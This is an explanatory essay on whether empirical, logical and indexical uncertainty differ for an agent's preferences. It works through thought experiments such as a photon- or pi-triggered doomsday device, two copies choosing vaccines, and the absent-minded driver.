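# Whether empirical, logical and indexical uncertainty differ in kind for what an agent prefers

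## The three kinds of uncertainty and what a utility function needs from them

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. In the standard theory, an agent has degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability, and preferences, which a *utility function* expresses by assigning numbers to outcomes. The probabilities represent everything the agent is unsure of. Under this theory, a doctor unsure of a diagnosis, a clerk unsure of a sum and a traveller unsure of the date should all assign a probability to each possibility and choose the option that does best on average.

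Some theorists have doubted that all three kinds of uncertainty can be treated the same way. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory of choice is still the best known, worried about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. In 1979 the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis each described people who know the relevant facts about the world but not which person in it they are. These cases first raised problems about belief, but they also raise one about preference, because an agent might reasonably want different things depending on which kind of uncertainty it has.

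### Two tests

We can distinguish the three kinds of uncertainty by asking whether unlimited calculation would resolve the uncertainty, and whether a complete description of the world that never uses "I", "here" or "now" would resolve it.

*Empirical uncertainty* is ignorance that a full description of the world would remove but calculation alone cannot. Bradley and Drechsler recount Savage's example in *Types of uncertainty* (2013): a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook cannot find out whether the egg is rotten by thinking harder, but a full description of the world would include that fact.

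*Logical uncertainty* is ignorance of what follows from what one already knows. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens by asking for the 10^100th digit of pi, and guesses that the reader will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Nobody has computed that digit, but anyone who knows what pi is has all the information needed to find it, and lacks only the computation. A description of the world would add to that information only if someone in the world had written the digit down.

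*Indexical uncertainty* is ignorance of who, where or when one is. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, but he stopped to rearrange his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that no substitute for "I" accounts for his stopping. For example, if he had forgotten his own name, he could have known that John Perry was making a mess and still kept looking for the shopper.

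| Kind of uncertainty | Unlimited calculation | Complete impersonal description |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | leaves the question open | settles it |
| Logical | settles it | adds nothing that the answer requires |
| Indexical | leaves the question open | can leave it open too |

Philosophers use possible worlds to distinguish empirical from indexical uncertainty. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, described impersonally. A *centred world* is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Someone with purely empirical uncertainty does not know which possible world is actual. Someone with purely indexical uncertainty knows which world is actual, but not which individual they are in it or what time it is.

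Purely indexical uncertainty is rarer than it seems. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) gives the example of waking without an alarm and wondering what time it is. The sleeper is ignorant of an impersonal fact about how long a certain body slept, although the uncertainty looks indexical. In every possible world there is exactly one time at which the sleeper wakes that morning, so different answers belong to different worlds. Adlam calls this *superficially* self-locating uncertainty. Even the supermarket case is not purely indexical, since a shopper normally knows some description that fits nobody else, and a full account of the world would include what the person fitting that description was doing.

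A strict case of indexical uncertainty has to exclude such descriptions. Adlam imagines an experimenter who makes two identical copies of a person, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can know every impersonal fact about the experiment and still wonder whether their own hair is green. Our intuitions about indexical uncertainty mostly come from ordinary situations, such as waking up and looking for the clock, so the strangeness of this case is a fair reason to be cautious about them.

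### Whether two kinds would be enough

Vladimir Slepnev argued in 2013 that empirical uncertainty is not a separate kind, because all uncertainty is either logical or indexical. When someone tosses a coin, the information in their mind either determines how it will land or does not. If it does, they could work out the result with infinite mathematical power, so their uncertainty is logical, in principle no different from uncertainty about a digit of pi. If it does not, Slepnev reasoned, the world must contain several copies of the thrower who have the same information but will see the coin land differently, because with only one copy, infinite mathematical power would be enough to work out the result. Any uncertainty that would remain even with such power is therefore indexical, since the thrower does not know which copy they are.

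A reader objected that the argument lacked a premise, and offered ignorance of the laws of nature as a case that fits neither class. A person in the Stone Age surely lacked the evidence to deduce the laws of physics by mathematics alone, and on any ordinary view our world does not contain copies of that person living under different fundamental laws. The argument works only if "the world" means something like the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists. Slepnev conceded that he had assumed Tegmark's multiverse and that, since he was not certain it exists, his doubt about it was a third kind of uncertainty.

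So empirical uncertainty remains a distinct kind, but its boundary with indexical uncertainty depends on what exists. For example, the result of a coin toss might depend on a quantum event. If history takes a single course, ignorance of the result is empirical. If every result instead occurs in some branch of a larger reality, a complete description of that reality lists all the results but doesn't specify which branch the thrower is in, so the thrower's ignorance is indexical. Adlam accordingly counts a whole multiverse as one possible world. The two situations feel the same to the thrower, who can therefore be empirically uncertain about whether their uncertainty about the coin is indexical. This problem doesn't arise for a digit of pi, because the digit is the same in every branch.

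Empirical uncertainty can also be formally treated as a kind of indexical uncertainty. Lewis proposed replacing possible worlds with centred worlds throughout decision theory, assigning probabilities and utilities to the centred worlds, and thought that "very little" else would change. An ordinary proposition such as "the egg is rotten" becomes the set of all centred worlds that lie in rotten-egg worlds. This translation loses nothing, but it leaves open the important question of whether utilities behave as well on centred worlds as they did on possible worlds.

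### Expected utility and what it takes for granted

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses without numbers. Let a walk in the dry with free hands have utility 10, a walk with an umbrella utility 6 whatever the weather, and a soaking utility 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which beats 6. If the chance of rain is 50%, the figure falls to 5 and the umbrella wins. In general, for an act *f* and states of the world *s*ᵢ with probabilities *P*(*s*ᵢ),

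$$U(f)=\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i)),$$

where *f*(*s*ᵢ) is the outcome of the act in that state and *u* is the utility function.

The number 6 means that the walker would be equally happy with an umbrella walk for certain and with a gamble that gives a 60% chance of the dry, free-handed walk and a 40% chance of the soaking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey four axioms, some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. The preferences determine everything about this function except its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

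One of the four is the *axiom of independence*. Under this axiom, if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then for any C and any probability *p* it likes "B with probability *p*, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability *p*, otherwise C". The case for the axiom is that the agent never gets C together with A or B, and when it does get C, it would have gotten C whichever gamble it picked. Savage's theory, which starts from states of the world instead of given probabilities, has a similar principle called the sure-thing principle, by which an agent comparing two acts may ignore every state in which they have the same outcome.

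The value of what happens if it rains must not depend on what would have happened if it had stayed dry. This rule lets the walker assign a soaking a utility of 0 by thinking about soakings alone. Many people's choices among money lotteries break the rule, and cases with copies of an agent challenge it in a different way. Even so, the argument for it is strong for ordinary empirical uncertainty, because only one of the alternatives is real.

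The theory also assumes that agents see every logical consequence of what they know, a condition called *logical omniscience*. Suppose the umbrella is in a locker that opens only if the googolth digit of pi (the 10^100th) is odd. The walker would like to treat "the digit is odd" as a state of the world with probability one half. But the digit's parity is the same in all possible worlds, so a probability distribution over possible worlds has to give "odd" either 1 or 0.

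Savage saw that, to comply fully with his theory, a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the problem "entirely general", and it extends well beyond mathematics. As the Alignment Forum's reference page *Logical Uncertainty* explains, nobody can judge how probable some evidence is on a hypothesis without knowing what the hypothesis implies, so limited reasoning also hinders ordinary learning from observation.

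### Utility before the world is known

An agent usually has to settle what it wants before it knows what the world is like. Even the umbrella calculation requires a number for getting soaked, which may never happen. Longer plans require settling more in advance. The founder of a charity, for example, writes down its purpose decades before anyone knows the circumstances in which trustees will apply it.

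Some theories of choice describe an *updateless* agent, which chooses the policy that looks best before it has observed anything and keeps to it afterwards. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. The agent must be able to value a policy's results across every situation it has not yet ruled out, which at the start may be nearly all of them.

A utility function also needs a domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to, and the agent has to describe those things somehow. Savage restricted his theory to "small worlds", in which one can "look before you leap" because all the contingencies and consequences are known in advance. In a grand world, one must "cross the bridge when you come to it". Bradley and Drechsler call it *state-space uncertainty* when an agent does not know how to draw up a complete list of states.

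If the list is wrong, the agent's preferences are affected as well as its beliefs. An eighteenth-century householder might believe, as many chemists then did, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and have a utility function that counts the caloric in the house. Caloric doesn't exist, so the function, read literally, assigns every house zero whether or not a fire is lit, and gives no reason to shut a window. If the function had instead assigned a number to each of a few kinds of fuel, it would have had no number for the first electric heater. The householder still wants to be warm, but neither the old function nor the new physics determines how to translate that function into one about moving molecules.

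The kinds of uncertainty also do not all fit the same domain. Possible worlds are enough for the egg, but they are too coarse for some indexical preferences. If Ann wants to lead and Bob wants to follow, both favour exactly the same worlds, those in which Ann leads and Bob follows, yet they want different things. Lewis's centred worlds can express the difference, since Ann ranks them highly when the person at the centre leads, and Bob when that person follows.

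The obvious way to handle logical uncertainty is to add *impossible worlds*, described states of affairs that contain a hidden contradiction, such as one where a digit of pi differs from its actual value. A utility function could then assign a number both to the locker opening and to its not opening, although one of these cannot happen. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that this describes how a limited mind works. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Schwarz finds no plausible account of an impossible situation the player might have been imagining, whether one where the opponent's bishop could not make the threatening move or one where its arrival was somehow no threat. The player knew each step but had not put the steps together, so the problem is access to information the player already had.

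The chess example is persuasive about belief, but awkward for anyone who wants to give the impossible alternative a utility. Such a utility is still needed, because a person who must bet on the googolth digit before computing it has to compare winning with losing, and so has to put some value on a result that may be mathematically impossible.

### Three questions about preference

The question of whether the kinds of uncertainty differ for what an agent prefers is too vague to answer directly, but it divides into three questions that one can ask about any particular case.

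1. Do the alternatives exist side by side?
2. Can each alternative be given a utility without looking at the others?
3. Does learning the answer change only beliefs, or also what is valued?

The answers are easy for the cook. The one egg is either good or rotten, and the cook can value a spoiled omelette without thinking about a good one. The cook learns something by smelling the egg, but still wants what any cook wanted before, an omelette without a rotten egg.

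The copies with dyed hair differ on the first point, since both exist and will go on to live their lives. The answer on the second point can therefore differ too, because an agent who cares about how the two fare together (whether they fare equally, say, or whether at least one does well) cannot value one life while ignoring the other. But an agent who simply adds up the welfare of everybody alive can value the copies one at a time, whether or not they share a world. Coexistence makes it easier to have preferences about the whole set of alternatives, but does not require an agent to have them.

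The question about learning is the hardest to apply, because an agent may act differently either because its beliefs changed or because its preferences did. Perry stopped chasing the shopper because his belief changed; he had wanted a clean floor throughout. Now suppose an experimenter offers a prize to the green-haired copy, who may share it. Before looking in the mirror, both copies might favour sharing. Afterwards, the green-haired one might prefer to keep it all. We can describe this as a constant wish, "that I do well", combined with new information about who "I" is, or as a change in whose welfare counts for more. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, and the choice between them depends on whether the utility function is defined over centred worlds or possible worlds.

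Adlam's view makes the boundary even less secure. In a long run of bets on an ordinary random process, the process determines which probabilities will earn the most, so an agent that wants money has reason to adopt them. But no physical process assigns a person to the green-haired copy or the blue-haired one. Adlam concludes that in strict indexical cases, as far as practical rationality goes, an agent's probability of being this copy merely encodes its practical goals. If that is right, part of what looks like belief in these cases is preference. Those who think rationality requires a particular probability here, such as one half for each of two identical copies, will reject this conclusion.

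### Differences in resolution and differences in preference

The three kinds differ in how an agent resolves them. The cook smells the egg, the mathematician computes, and the copy finds a mirror. They also differ in how well they fit *conditionalization*, the usual rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The rule makes an agent permanently certain of what it has learned, which suits facts about eggs. But a professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon will have to give up that certainty within the hour, even though he made no mistake. The rule doesn't help with the digit of pi either, because an agent that satisfied the theory would have been certain of the digit before starting.

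The claim that the kinds also differ in what an agent should want is a separate one and needs its own argument. The cook could find out about the egg by smelling it or by asking the farmer, and the omelette is worth the same either way. The post *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* argues that reasoning about an unknown digit is no more confusing than reasoning about any other unknown. Someone can accept that view about probabilities and still prefer one kind of gamble to the other. Conversely, someone can think that logical uncertainty needs a new theory of belief and still accept the same bets on a digit as on an egg.

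Bradley and Drechsler also defend irreducible types of uncertainty, but on different grounds. They distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about how much outcomes are worth, about what an act would lead to in each state, and about what the possible states are. They argue that one can convert the last three into the first only by making the first more severe, which leaves the agent with less basis for any precise probability.

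Severity in their sense is how exact a judgement the agent's information supports. An agent may have equally good grounds for assigning probability one half to an egg being rotten, a digit being odd and hair being green, and still care which of the three decides something that matters to it.

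## A doomsday device set off by a photon or by a digit of pi

In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant described a device that has an even chance of destroying the Earth. One version fires a photon at a half-silvered mirror and destroys the Earth if the mirror reflects it. Another version computes a digit of pi and destroys the Earth if the digit is odd. Garrabrant preferred the photon version and expected most people to agree, because it feels safer to keep the world in half of the universes than to risk losing it in all of them. He thought this was a real preference and not a bias. To him, destroying the world in all of the universes is much more than twice as bad as destroying it in half of them.

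His example was the trillionth digit, but people had already computed it, and a reader looked it up and reported that it is 2. The googolth digit, which *Logical Uncertainty* uses, is a better example.

### Why the photon has two results

Garrabrant's "universes" come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. After the photon meets the mirror, quantum theory describes it as a combination of "reflected" and "let through", and gives each part a weight, here one half. On most accounts, the weight is the probability of seeing that result. In Everett's interpretation, both results happen.

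David Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains why with the example of a cat. Someone who looks at a living cat sees a living cat, and someone who looks at a dead cat sees a dead one. If the cat's state combines "alive" and "dead", the equations act on each part separately, so the observer's state comes to combine seeing a living cat and seeing a dead one. The air and the surroundings also interact with the cat, and soon the state of the whole planet has two parts, each of which looks like an ordinary Earth and has almost no effect on the other. Wallace calls these parts worlds. They are also commonly called *branches*, which avoids confusion with possible worlds.

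With the photon device, the Earth survives in one branch but not in the other. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) treats the question of which branch one is in as indexical, and it is indexical here too. Both of the photon's results exist, whereas the digit of pi has only one value.

### The share of branches that survive

Among the branches that lie ahead when someone switches the device on, let *f* be the share, by weight, in which the Earth survives. We have to use weight because, as Wallace points out, branches have no definite number. Someone who counts 100 of them at one scale may count 10,000 at a finer one.

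The photon makes *f* equal to ½ for certain. The digit makes it either 1 or 0, with a probability of one half each. For a utility function *u*, the two devices are therefore worth

$$\text{photon: } u(\tfrac12)\qquad\qquad \text{digit: } \tfrac12 u(1)+\tfrac12 u(0).$$

| Utility function | Photon | Digit | Better device |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*f* | 0.71 | 0.50 | photon |
| *f* | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
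| *f*² | 0.25 | 0.50 | digit |

An agent with utility √*f* shares Garrabrant's preference. Losing half of the branches lowers its utility by 0.29, and losing all of them lowers it by 1, about 3.4 times as much. The preference is strong enough that this agent would refuse to swap the photon device for a digit device that spares the Earth on seven of the ten possible digits, even though the swap would raise the average share of surviving branches from 50% to 70%.

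### A theorem or an idea

The AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake has applied Garrabrant's distinction to planning. Suppose there are two equally good plans for saving the world. One works only if a certain theorem is true and the other only if somebody has a clever idea, and the planner thinks each of these is 70% likely. Leake favours the plan that needs the idea, because quantum events seem to influence whether a person thinks of something, so the idea should turn up in some branches. The plan that needs the theorem fails in every branch if the theorem is false. Leake generally advises being certain about logical matters where possible and letting the remaining uncertainty be indexical, so that things go well somewhere.

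If the idea occurs in exactly 70% of branches, the plan that needs it has a value of 0.84 under the utility function √*f*, against 0.70 for the plan that needs the theorem. With utility *f*, both plans have a value of 0.70. With *f*², the theorem plan is better, at 0.70 against 0.49. One of Leake's readers could see the appeal of the theorem plan, finding something noble in everyone succeeding or failing together. The other plan is certain to lose 30% of branches.

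But being 70% confident in a person is different from expecting success in 70% of branches. Much of the planner's doubt will be about things already fixed, such as the person's ability. If the planner thinks the idea is equally likely to occur in 90% of branches or in 50%, the average is still 70%, but the value under √*f* falls slightly, to 0.83. If the planner is instead 70% sure that it occurs in every branch and 30% sure that it occurs in none, the value is 0.70, and the plan loses its whole advantage. Leake's advice applies only to the part of the doubt that quantum events will settle, and nobody knows how large that part is for human ideas.

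### Whether the curve does all the work

One of Garrabrant's readers replied that making utility non-linear in the number of surviving universes is enough to explain his preference. The table supports this, but the non-linearity matters only because many branches exist. With a single Earth, *f* is either 0 or 1, and all three functions are equal at those points. The agent calculates expected utility in the usual way for both devices, but the photon leaves half of the branches surviving, an outcome the digit cannot produce. This fits Garrabrant's broader suggestion that indexical uncertainty belongs with preferences and logical uncertainty with beliefs.

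The best argument for utility that curves like √*f* may be one about copies. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that we live in a simulation, that 100 identical copies of it are running, and that the organisation paying for them is nearly out of money. It can keep one copy for certain, or take a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average one copy survives either way, but Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because extra identical copies seem to add little. A commenter noted that risk aversion about money doesn't automatically carry over to copies. People are careful with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, and risk aversion about copies needs a similar reason.

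For identical copies, the reason could be that shutting down 99 of them destroys only duplicates. This reason is weaker for branches, which soon contain different people living different lives, and Dai accepts that the intuition does not fully extend to them. The remaining argument is that the last surviving humanity has a value beyond that of its members, much as someone might do more to save the last fifty pandas than fifty out of 100,000.

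Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, argues that rational agents must treat branch weights just as they treat probabilities, which would make the photon and the digit equally good. His theorem covers only quantum bets, and where the only outcomes are survival and destruction, √*f* and *f* rank all these bets the same way. But once we add a digit, one of his conditions, *diachronic consistency*, poses a problem for √*f*. It requires that if an agent's successors in every branch will prefer one option to another, the agent should already prefer that they take it.

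Suppose a harmless photon splits the world into two equal halves, one of which is then safe. In the other half, the agent must choose between device A, which uses a photon and spares the Earth in 40% of the branches ahead, and device B, which uses a digit of pi and spares the Earth with probability one half. If the agent counts only the branches ahead, it values A at √0.4 = 0.63 and B at 0.50, so it picks A. Before the split, it would have counted the safe half too. It would then have valued A at √0.7 = 0.84 and B at ½ × 1 + ½ × √0.5 = 0.85, so it would have wanted its successor to pick B.

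Adding the same safe half to both options has reversed the agent's preference, which the axiom of independence forbids. The agent has some excuse, because the usual argument for the axiom is that only one of the alternatives is real, and here both halves are. But Wallace also defends the axiom on practical grounds, since branching happens trillions of times a second, on any rough count, and an agent constantly in conflict with its later selves could not act on any plan.

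The agent can avoid the conflict if it keeps counting the safe half after the split. If it stops, it has changed what it values as well as what it believes, which does not happen to someone who learns that a digit is even. But an agent that keeps counting the safe half must, to be consistent, also count every branch that split off earlier, including those where nobody built a doomsday device. If only 1% of Earths by weight have the device, the photon leaves 99.5% of all Earths standing and the digit leaves either 100% or 99%. Under √*f* these prospects are worth 0.997497 and 0.997494, so the agent barely prefers the photon. A commenter on Dai's case made the similar point that indifference about the gamble seems more reasonable if somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running.

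Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, denies that rationality requires averaging over branches. If every branch is real, an agent can care about the whole collection, just as a parent can care about how an inheritance is divided. Leaving $1,100 to each of six children and $1,000 to the seventh makes no child worse off than leaving $1,000 to each, yet many people would think it worse because it is unfair. Price seems right that an agent may have such preferences. But the agent still has to decide which branches belong to the collection, and the square-root agent either disagrees with its later selves or ends up nearly indifferent.

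### Correlated risks

A reader of Leake's essay suggested that what matters is whether risks are correlated across worlds. An agent with utility √*f* prefers uncorrelated risks, and choosing an indexical risk over a logical one is only one way to get them.

Two cases with physical coins show this. In the first, someone tossed a coin yesterday and sealed it in a box, and tomorrow people in every branch will open the box and destroy the Earth if the coin shows heads. In the second, people in each branch will toss a new coin tomorrow, with quantum events settling how it lands, and destroy the Earth if it lands heads. Counting branches from today, the sealed coin makes *f* either 0 or 1, while the new coins make it ½. Under √*f*, the sealed coin has an expected value of 0.50 and the new coins 0.71, the same values as the digit and the photon.

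Someone who accepts many-worlds could object that the sealed coin may also have landed the other way, in branches that split off yesterday. An unmeasured constant of nature avoids this problem if it has the same value in every branch. Uncertainty about the constant is empirical, but a device that depended on it would be just as risky as the digit device.

Logical uncertainty can also be uncorrelated across branches. Suppose a quantum random number generator in each branch picks a distant position in pi, and whether the digit there is odd or even determines whether the device goes off. If odd and even digits are about equally common at those positions, roughly half of the branches survive. Someone who knows which position the generator picked is uncertain only about mathematics, yet under √*f* this device is as good as the one set off by a photon.

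The correlation reply therefore succeeds. The digit made a good example because a single mathematical fact is the same in every branch, but once the agent knows how the risks are correlated, it has no reason to care which kind of uncertainty is involved.

This also leads to different practical advice. *is there work looking at the implications of many worlds qm* proposes that, if extinction is likely, people should try more varied strategies so that a greater fraction of branches find one that works. Suppose one of two policies is fatal and nobody knows which. If every branch adopts the same policy, *f* is 0 or 1, but if a photon determines the policy, *f* is ½ for certain. The average share of survivors is the same either way, so varying equally promising strategies only makes it more likely that some branches survive. Deliberate variety may also be unnecessary, because random molecular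 motion affects which genes a child inherits, so over a few centuries different branches will have different people making different decisions anyway.

### Harms other than disappearance

Another of Garrabrant's readers said their preference for the photon depended on the harm. They had no preference if the device kicked a puppy instead of destroying the world. They came closer to indifference if the destruction was painful, or if there was a 1% indexical chance that the world would go on anyway. The reader later withdrew the comment, but the 1% chance is a useful test.

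With that chance added, the photon device leaves 50.5% of branches intact, and the digit device leaves either 100% or 1%. The square-root agent still prefers the photon, by 0.71 to 0.55. Someone who becomes indifferent must have a different utility function, perhaps one that gives ½*f* plus a bonus of ½ if any branch survives. In the original case, this function gives the photon 0.75 and the digit 0.50, but with the 1% chance it gives both 0.7525.

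Wanting at least one branch to survive is a poor reason to choose the photon device, because real devices can fail and Wallace expects essentially everything physically possible to happen in some branch. Earth would then survive in some branches even with the digit device, so the agent would get its bonus either way.

Concern about suffering can even reverse the preference, because the photon guarantees that there will be victims, while the digit gives an even chance that there will be none. Price imagines losing a leg to a shark and learning that surgeons will replace it by copying his whole body and taking a leg from the copy. He would be troubled by what happened to the copy even if it woke up in another branch with a very low weight, because its suffering would be real. Anyone who likewise sees the photon device as certain death for real people in half of the branches has a reason to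 choose the digit.

### If many-worlds is false

Many-worlds remains controversial. In some rival theories the combined state physically collapses into one result, and in others a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. Wallace argues that these theories reproduce only a small part of quantum mechanics' successful predictions. But if one of them is right, the photon has a single result, *f* is 0 or 1 for both devices, and both devices have a value of 0.50 under all three utility functions. Uncertainty about the photon is then empirical, and the argument gives no reason to treat it differently from uncertainty about the digit.

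The argument could still work if there are many Earths for some other reason. Wallace notes that current observations support a spatially infinite universe, which would contain people as similar to us as we like. If they also built photon devices, about half of their Earths would survive, but if they built digit devices, either all or none would, because the digit of pi is the same everywhere.

An agent that is unsure whether many-worlds is true can average over the possibilities. If it gives many-worlds a probability of one half, and otherwise expects a single Earth, an agent with utility √*f* values the photon at 0.60 and the digit at 0.50. This agent prefers the photon whenever it gives many-worlds a probability above zero, and under the same condition an agent with utility *f*² prefers the digit. These figures assume that saving the only Earth is worth as much as saving the Earth in every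 branch of many-worlds, and an agent could reasonably value the two differently.

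## Two copies and three buttons

The agent with utility √*f* broke the axiom of independence because it cared about several branches together. In 2009 Wei Dai described a simpler case with the same feature that does not depend on any view of quantum mechanics. An experimenter copies a sleeping person, and the original and the clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Neither person knows which one they are, and both want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works.

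Dai gave no probabilities, but suppose that exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be it. The two people have the same mind and the same evidence, so they press the same button. If they press A, both get vaccine A, and the chance that at least one person is protected is 0.5. The same goes for B. If they press C, they get one vaccine each, and one of them is certain to be protected.

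### Why "vaccine A for me" has no utility

The usual method would treat "I am the original" and "I am the clone" like rain and dry weather in the umbrella example. Let *a* be the utility of "vaccine A for me", *b* the utility of "vaccine B for me", and *q* the probability of being the original. The buttons are then worth

$$A:\ a\qquad\qquad B:\ b\qquad\qquad C:\ qa+(1-q)b.$$

The value of button C is an average of *a* and *b*, so it cannot be greater than both. No choice of *a*, *b* and *q* therefore ranks C as the best button, although it clearly is.

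The method fails because the value of a dose of vaccine A depends on which vaccine the other person has received. If the other person has received vaccine A, another dose of it adds nothing to the chance that somebody is protected. If the other person has received vaccine B, a dose of A raises that chance from 0.5 to 1. A single utility for "vaccine A for me" can't reflect both facts.

This breaks the axiom of independence. It is better for the original to get a different vaccine from the clone, so the person prefers "A if I am the original, otherwise B" to "B if I am the original, otherwise B", but also prefers "B if I am the original, otherwise A" to "A if I am the original, otherwise A". The two comparisons differ only in the "otherwise" outcome, which under the axiom should not affect whether the person prefers A or B for the original.

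A physical coin doesn't cause this problem. A single patient who gets vaccine A on heads and vaccine B on tails has a 0.5 chance of protection, the same as if they were certain to get A or certain to get B, because nobody gets vaccine B if the coin lands heads.

In Dai's terms, the two copies interact *preferentially*, through what the person wants. Locations can also interact physically. One of Dai's readers imagined someone who enters a room twice and doesn't remember the first visit during the second. Button X pays $100 whenever it works. Button Y pays $150, but only once. Both work with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, pressing Y on both visits earns $112.50 on average, and pressing X on both earns $100. At 90%, Y earns $148.50 and X earns $180. The value of pressing Y depends on whether the other visit has already used up the prize, even though Y always looks better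 when a single press is considered alone.

### Describing both copies at once

The repair is to let each outcome describe what both people get. "Both get A" and "both get B" have utility 0.5, and "one of each" has utility 1. Button C leads to "one of each" whether the person pressing it is the original or the clone, so its expected utility is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1, and *q* cancels out. Dai concluded that the probability of being the original does not affect the decision. Dai thought such probabilities could get meaning in a theory of choice only from how the theory uses them.

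Some readers thought there was no problem. One argued that being at a different location is a different state of the world, which expected utility can handle like any other. This works if the states are centred worlds, because a world centred on the original still contains the clone and the clone's dose. Another reader turned the case into a game between strangers in rooms 1 and 2, who each win $100 if they choose different numbers and each have a third button marked "my room number". This second reader found the answer obvious and asked what was interesting about it. Dai replied that game theory gets the answer right because it accounts for the interaction, and that its calculation doesn't use the probability of being in room 1 either.

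Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same discussion, explained the difference by counting. If two players each have three options, there are nine joint results but only six separate ones, and six numbers cannot express every preference that nine can. With the vaccines, suppose the original's dose and the clone's dose each had a utility of its own, and the total was their sum. Writing the original's vaccine first, we would have

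$$u(AA)+u(BB)=u(AB)+u(BA),$$

because both sides add up the same four numbers. In Dai's case the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

Other goals do satisfy the equation.

| What the person wants | Button A | Button B | Button C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one protected (chance) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both protected (chance) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| As many protected as possible (average number) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
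| "That I am protected" (chance) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone with either of the last two goals can value each dose separately and accept the axiom. Someone can also have either of the first two goals without any indexical uncertainty. For example, a parent of twins who wants at least one of them protected would also give them different vaccines. Nobody would value the twins' doses separately and average them by the probability of being each twin. Dai's case is confusing because "I am the original" and "I am the clone" look like rival possibilities, even though both people exist and both get a dose.

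Knowing one's location can still be useful. Suppose the experimenter removes button C. If both copies press the same button, they have a 0.5 chance of success. If each tosses a coin to choose between A and B, they get different vaccines half the time, and the chance rises to 0.75. If the rooms had labels, the original could press A and the clone B, and they would be certain to succeed. A coin that the person tossed before the copying would not help, because both copies would remember the same result.

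### A driver who cannot tell two junctions apart

Economists had already studied a similar problem involving one person with a bad memory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) described a driver planning his way home from a bar. If he leaves the highway at the first junction, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0), if he leaves at the second, he gets home (payoff 4), and if he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

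If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always goes straight he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he goes straight with probability *p* at each junction, his average payoff is

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

Its slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3.

Randomising beats both fixed choices only if the driver randomises afresh at each junction. Separate tosses sometimes get him home, which neither fixed choice can do. As Piccione and Rubinstein note, settling the whole plan with one toss at the bar gains him nothing, since it only mixes the motel with the disaster. For an expected-utility maximiser, a gamble is never better than the best thing it might yield, and the driver's plan fits this rule because it might get him home. If the outcomes are whole trips, his plan is ordinary expected-utility maximisation.

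The trouble starts on the road. With *p* = 2/3, he reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so of every five arrivals at a junction, three are at the first. On arriving at one, he therefore thinks he is at the first with probability 0.6. Suppose he holds that number fixed and picks a new *p* for this junction and any later one. He now expects

$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,(4-3p),$$

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. The change seems to raise his payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who used *p* = 1/3 throughout would average only 1. He has learned nothing since leaving the bar, where he knew he would reach a junction, and he wants what he wanted then.

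One mistake is using 0.6, which came from the rule he is giving up. At *p* = 1/3 he would reach the second junction less often, so the probability of being at the first would be 0.75. The best *p* would then be 1/2, which changes the probability again. These corrections settle at *p* = 4/9. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) credit the economist Barton Lipman with describing an approach that gives this answer. A commenter on Dai's discussion let the probability vary with *p*, which gives about 0.53. That method counts a trip past both junctions twice, although it pays only once.

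| What the driver does at a junction | *p* | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plan from the bar | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Fixes the probabilities and varies both choices | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Repeats this until rule and probabilities agree | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Lets the probabilities vary with *p* | 0.53 | 1.28 |

### Varying only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there was any paradox. A driver at one junction can decide only what to do there. He has to take his behaviour at the other junction as given, while knowing that he will reason the same way at both.

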